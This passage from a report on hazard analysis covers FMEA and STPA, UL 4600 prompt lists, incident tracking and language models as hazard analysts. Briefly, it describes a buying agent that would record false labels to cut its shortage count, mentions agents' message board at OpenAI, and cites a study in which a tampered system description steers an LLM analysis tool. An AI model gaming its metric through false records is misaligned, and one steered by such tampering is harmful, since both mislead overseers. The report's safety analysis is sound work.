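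A template can include a required field for hazards that fit nowhere else. Such a field is easy to add, but one labelled "other hazards" probably won't help much. The students in the car experiment underestimated the share that belonged under "all other problems", and more than four in five model cards on Hugging Face had no completed limitations section.

Specific wording should help, because people give more weight to a possibility when someone describes it in detail. The warehouse's form could have these two fields:

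- How could customers go without essential goods while every part works as specified?
- What would the buying agent do if it cared only about the number of recorded shortages?

Someone answering the first question might notice that the forecaster counts the agent's orders as demand. The second question points fairly directly to false labels. To write either question, the template's designer needs some idea of what the old form missed, so it makes sense to run the tests above before choosing the wording.

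A team in a hurry will write "none identified" in either field. Faking an answer is harder if the team must also record who looked, what they examined and what evidence would change their minds, much as developers record defeaters in a safety case. Teams can still copy that text from one year's form to the next, so a reviewer could occasionally repeat the search before reading the recorded answer, then compare the results.

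### A second method or a second team

Using both FMEA and STPA makes sense if each has its own gaps. On the car brakes, the two methods together produced 30 distinct hazards, about 40% more than either analyst found alone. But in the hospital study, a second team using the same worksheet increased the list from 50 failures to 83, a 66% increase. The systems were too different to compare these percentages directly, but a second team can clearly find more failures without a new method, so a company shouldn't credit a second method with everything that a second analyst finds.

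*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how an AI company could start: choose one threat, assign one or two people to analyse it with STPA, and compare the hazards they find with those the company had already identified by other means. Somebody who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. This is a small expense for a leading developer, and the comparison would produce some of the evidence that is now scarce. To separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts, the company could have a second team of the same size spend the same time on the same threat using its existing technique.

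Engineers who pair methods can also take a shortcut by rewording the first analysis to fit the second template. "Valve fails to open" in an FMEA becomes "open command not given" in an STPA with very little thought, and one person could convert a whole worksheet this way in a day. Both documents would be complete, but the second would add nothing to the first. Giving the second analysis to different people, who see the first list only when they have finished, would prevent this but duplicate some work.

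### Prompt lists for driverless cars

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, relies heavily on prompts. Underwriters Laboratories, a standards body, published it in April 2020. The standard sets out what companies' safety cases must address, but does not tell them which sensors or tests to use. Each requirement comes with "prompt elements", or topics to consider, which are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

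The first edition ran to 281 pages. Its topics include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads that are hard to see on a freshly paved black road, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, describes the contents as all the "Did you think of that?" things to consider.

Many of the prompts go beyond the vehicle's parts. In a presentation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list roads, data networks, emergency responders, maintenance and the company's own processes among the standard's subjects. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a highly recommended prompt to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. If each of 1,000 hazards causes a crash once in 10 million hours, each might look acceptable on its own row, but together they would cause a crash every 10,000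 hours.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023) states in its scope that the prompt lists are non-exhaustive and that design teams are expected to add to them. The car experiment gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough, because its participants read a similar warning and still neglected the missing causes. People might naturally trust a list that fills hundreds of pages even more. The standard also explicitly excludes how well a human driver stays alert and takes back control, so a company whose cars hand control back to people needs another analysis for that.

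Koopman emphasises that companies have to address only the topics that matter for their vehicle. This keeps the work manageable, but someone has to decide which topics those are. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that technical experts on the development team assess the substance of the safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable. A team that wrote a sentence under every prompt might pass that audit without thinking hard about any of the prompts.

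Most of the people who praise UL 4600 in the trade press helped to write it, and their support is informed opinion, not measurement. The standard is well suited to a planted-hazard test, in which researchers would give its prompt list to half of the teams and plant some hazards that are on the list and others that are not. The teams with the list should find more of the listed hazards. If they found fewer of the unlisted ones than the other teams did, the list would be drawing their attention away from those hazards.

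### Incidents that fit no row

A company can also keep a record of incidents that its forms did not anticipate. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are similar. As Fratrik and Nneji describe them, developers use these measurements to check whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the road looks as expected. After an alert, developers should look for the root cause and then change the vehicle or its safety case.

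The same habit could improve a template. After each incident, someone would check whether any row had predicted it. The share of incidents that no row predicted is a running measure of the blind spot. At the two hospitals, that share was 9 out of 22, or 41%. Adding the prompt "dose not given" would have covered seven of the nine.

Revision also has drawbacks. Underwriters Laboratories expects to update UL 4600 every year or two, but according to the unofficial guide, changing it too often would force companies to keep reworking their safety cases. Forms also tend to grow, because it is easier to justify adding a field after an accident than deleting an old one. Requiring every new field to replace or merge with an existing one would slow this growth, though it might occasionally remove a field whose usefulness had gone unnoticed.

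The quality of the record depends on the reports it receives. Staff who must choose a category from a menu will often pick the nearest one, which makes it look as if the form already covered the incident. A "none of these" option would help, as long as choosing it doesn't create much extra paperwork. Somebody with authority also has to read the entries. At OpenAI, staff noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, but the tests were still running in July.

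### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models could make most of these remedies quicker to carry out, because they can draft hundreds of rows in minutes. The value of those rows depends on whether they contain hazards that people would have missed.

Early tests of language models for safety analysis had mixed results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for an STPA of emergency brakes and of a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate on its own because it was unreliable, but might outperform human experts with careful design. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models worked alone. Newer models are much more capable, so these findings are a poor guide to what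 a model could do today.

Some of the most impressive figures measure whether a model's answers are correct and useful, not how many hazards it misses. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that people judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions from a language model (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful. A model that listed 50 obvious hazards but left out one that later killed someone would still score 100% on this measure. The model may also have seen the worked answers during training, because the system it analyzed was an aircraft brake from the STPA Handbook, which is free online.

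There is some direct evidence that models add to human lists. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes work by Xu, with case studies including electric scooters and car seats, in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed. Another person would probably have found some missed failure modes too, as the hospital teams did, so a fair test would compare the model's additions with those of a fresh analyst.

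*SAFARI* (2026) supports the worry about plausible text. It tested nine leading models on records of real hazard analyses from the car industry, all concerning one malfunction, in which a car drives or pulls when it shouldn't. The models wrote believable descriptions of hazards but were unreliable at classifying the risk. They often left out the driving situation or misjudged "controllability" (how well the people involved could avoid harm). Boeing similarly misjudged how well its pilots could avoid harm. A well-written description could make this error harder to catch, because a reviewer who finds it convincing may accept the rating beside it.

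In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, groups with AI assistance produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot companion than groups without it, but that figure includes benefits and remedies. The assisted groups listed 96 risks, against 80 for the others. For the kidney system, they listed 46 against 42. The researchers noticed that the risks people raised were more about wider systems and long-term effects, while the model's were mostly about what an AI model can or can't do. This was an impression from reading the ideas, not a count, and the tool used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. If newer models have the same tendency, they would draw a team's attention towards a single component of the system being analysed, its AI model.

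Language models seem well suited to work that is too tedious for people. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which analyzed a system built around language models, found them effective at going through a checklist of ways in which each command could be unsafe. An analyst could also use a model to look for emergent failures. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, more than any team would be willing to go through, but a model could consider how each pair might cause harm with both parts working as specified. Someone would still have to read the answers, which would take more than 80 hours at a minute each. A second model could filter them, but it might discard the strangest ones, which could be the ones worth keeping.

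Teams that all consult the same model will tend to find and miss the same hazards, so their lists would overlap heavily and a capture-recapture estimate of the total would be far too low. People should therefore write their own lists before they see the model's. Many workshop participants already preferred this order. One said that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

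A language-model tool for hazard analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds several, including a tampered system description that steers the results and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An engineer's signature is the usual safeguard, but it can quickly become a formality. At the Department of Energy's rate, a team would need about 33 hours to discuss 100 parts with three failure modes each. If a model wrote those 300 rows, one engineer could approve them in an afternoon, but without the discussion that the hospital researchers considered valuable.
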